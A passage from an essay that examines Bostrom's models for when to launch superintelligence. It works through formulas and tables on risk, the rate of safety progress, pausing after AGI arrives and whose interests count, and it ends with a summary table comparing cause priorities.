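This is true for any x below 97%. If success would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, P, shrinks at a continuous rate g. Each year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about gP. But people also die while they wait, at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, compared with m₁ = 1/1,400 after success. Balancing the two, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to:

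(m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, g is 0.105 and the best time is when the risk reaches 18.6%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table. From 20% it takes eight months, and from 5% there is no reason to wait. (The formula also exposes a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years, but it should be 31.4.)

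Very fast progress makes long waits unnecessary, and very slow progress makes them pointless unless the risk is extreme. Waits are longest when the risk is high and progress is slow but steady. In the next table, progress stays at 10% a year while the other assumptions change. Bostrom calculated the first four rows, and the last two apply the same reasoning to different stakes.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
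|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after success is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, each extra year of life matters less than the last | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Basic model, but success adds only 20 years of life | No wait | 10.8 years | 19.5 years | 24.0 years |
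| All future generations count | 9.4 years | 22.5 years | 31.2 years | 35.7 years |

The first four rows support Bostrom's description of his changes as robustness checks that leave the basic result intact, but all four assume a 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, someone facing a 20% risk should wait more than ten years instead of eight months. The result is therefore robust for people who already accept that superintelligence would nearly end ageing.

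Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference. Ordinary deaths then matter much less, because humanity survives them, and the main reason not to delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. The last row assumes a 0.2% yearly risk of that, or about 18% per century, so 0.002 replaces both the formula's whole numerator and the m₀ in its denominator. It is then best to launch once the AI risk has fallen below 2%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the background risk against the risk from AI, and finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

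Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves the other perspective for future work. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In another model he reviews, by the economist Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. There too, the planner tolerates much more risk if the AI also reduces deaths.

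Existing people don't all have the same interest in speed. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward, since the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait. He rejects the opposite view, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, because old age would be very different if medicine could restore people's health.

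### Hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. It comes from a model with two periods, one before anyone can build AGI and one after. He considers eight scenarios, two for each date in the table, and keeps the assumptions of discounting, better lives and diminishing value of extra years. The entries show how long it is best to pause once AGI exists, for three levels of risk at the start of the model.

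| Years until AGI | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3–4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 4–9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2–3.0 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.0–1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 0–4 months | 4–11 months | 4 months–1.3 years |

Pauses get shorter further down the table because researchers have already had years to reduce the risk. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, many would want it sooner. With AGI ten years away and a starting risk of 20%, they would do best to bring it forward by the full ten years and then pause for 1.3 years.

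All eight scenarios assume the same burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Researchers who can now study the real system reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year. This removes nearly half of the risk, which would take more than 12 years at 5% a year. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect some such burst, but he doesn't vary its size, so the agreement among the scenarios isn't evidence for it. If a year of work after AGI reduced the risk no more than a year before it, there would be no special reason to hurry to AGI and then stop.

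The 20-year rows now deserve less weight than the first two because AI systems have progressed quickly to longer tasks on the trend that Tadepalli uses. That trend makes the longer pauses more relevant, though it doesn't give a date for AGI, and systems could master long tasks and still fail at others. Bostrom says that no developer is clearly ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A developer with a three-month lead would be overtaken if it paused for 1.3 years, so even Bostrom's modest pauses would mostly require rivals or governments to cooperate.

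He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as secret military programmes, the pause becoming permanent, or a build-up of computing power that makes progress explosive when the pause ends. The models include none of these. The only harms they include from not pausing are the catastrophe itself and, in one variant, a rise in ordinary deaths.

Bostrom then adds safety tests, so that people can launch early if a system passes and wait if it fails. Testing increases the expected benefit in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. The expected benefit couldn't have fallen, because someone who responds sensibly to free information can't expect to lose by having it. Tests lengthen the average wait in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four.

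Critics mostly attacked the choice of whose interests count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under Bostrom's model he should wait less than a younger person, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. One commenter on the forum version said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting healthy years leaves these wishes out. Another said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. The simplest model does permit that, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 at risk.

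Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view as a complete ethics and was studying one part of a more plausible mixture. In another exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that governments already decide on a narrower basis than his, since they care little about foreigners or people in future millennia. That may be true, but it makes the model better at predicting what governments will do than at justifying it. A mixture also can't settle the date without specifying how much weight each view gets. Someone facing a 20% risk would wait eight months on one view and 22 years on the other, and the models give no reason to choose any particular date in between.

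### What held and what flipped

| Comparison | What held | What flipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar on resilient foods in 2022 against AI safety | Food won in 98–99% of draws, and keeps its lead if AGI is near and very dangerous | Three pessimistic inputs together in one model, five in the other |
| 100 millionth dollar on resilient foods against AI safety | Food won in 84–93% of draws | One or two pessimistic inputs, a cost four to six times higher, or AGI that is both near and very dangerous |
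| About $40 million on preparing for loss of industry against AI safety | 50–88% confidence in preparation | At the lower figure, there was no lead to flip |
| Existential-risk work against bed nets, counting 120–180 years | Existential-risk work was better in eight of nine scenarios | Removing less than about 0.17 basis points per billion dollars, or slight risk aversion where the work might well backfire |
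| Existential-risk work against cage-free campaigns, counting 120–180 years | Cage-free campaigns were better in all nine scenarios with Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | Lower welfare ranges, or a time limit of 1,500 years |
| Launching superintelligence soon against waiting decades | Short waits were best for existing people if the risk was low or safety progress was fast | Counting future generations |
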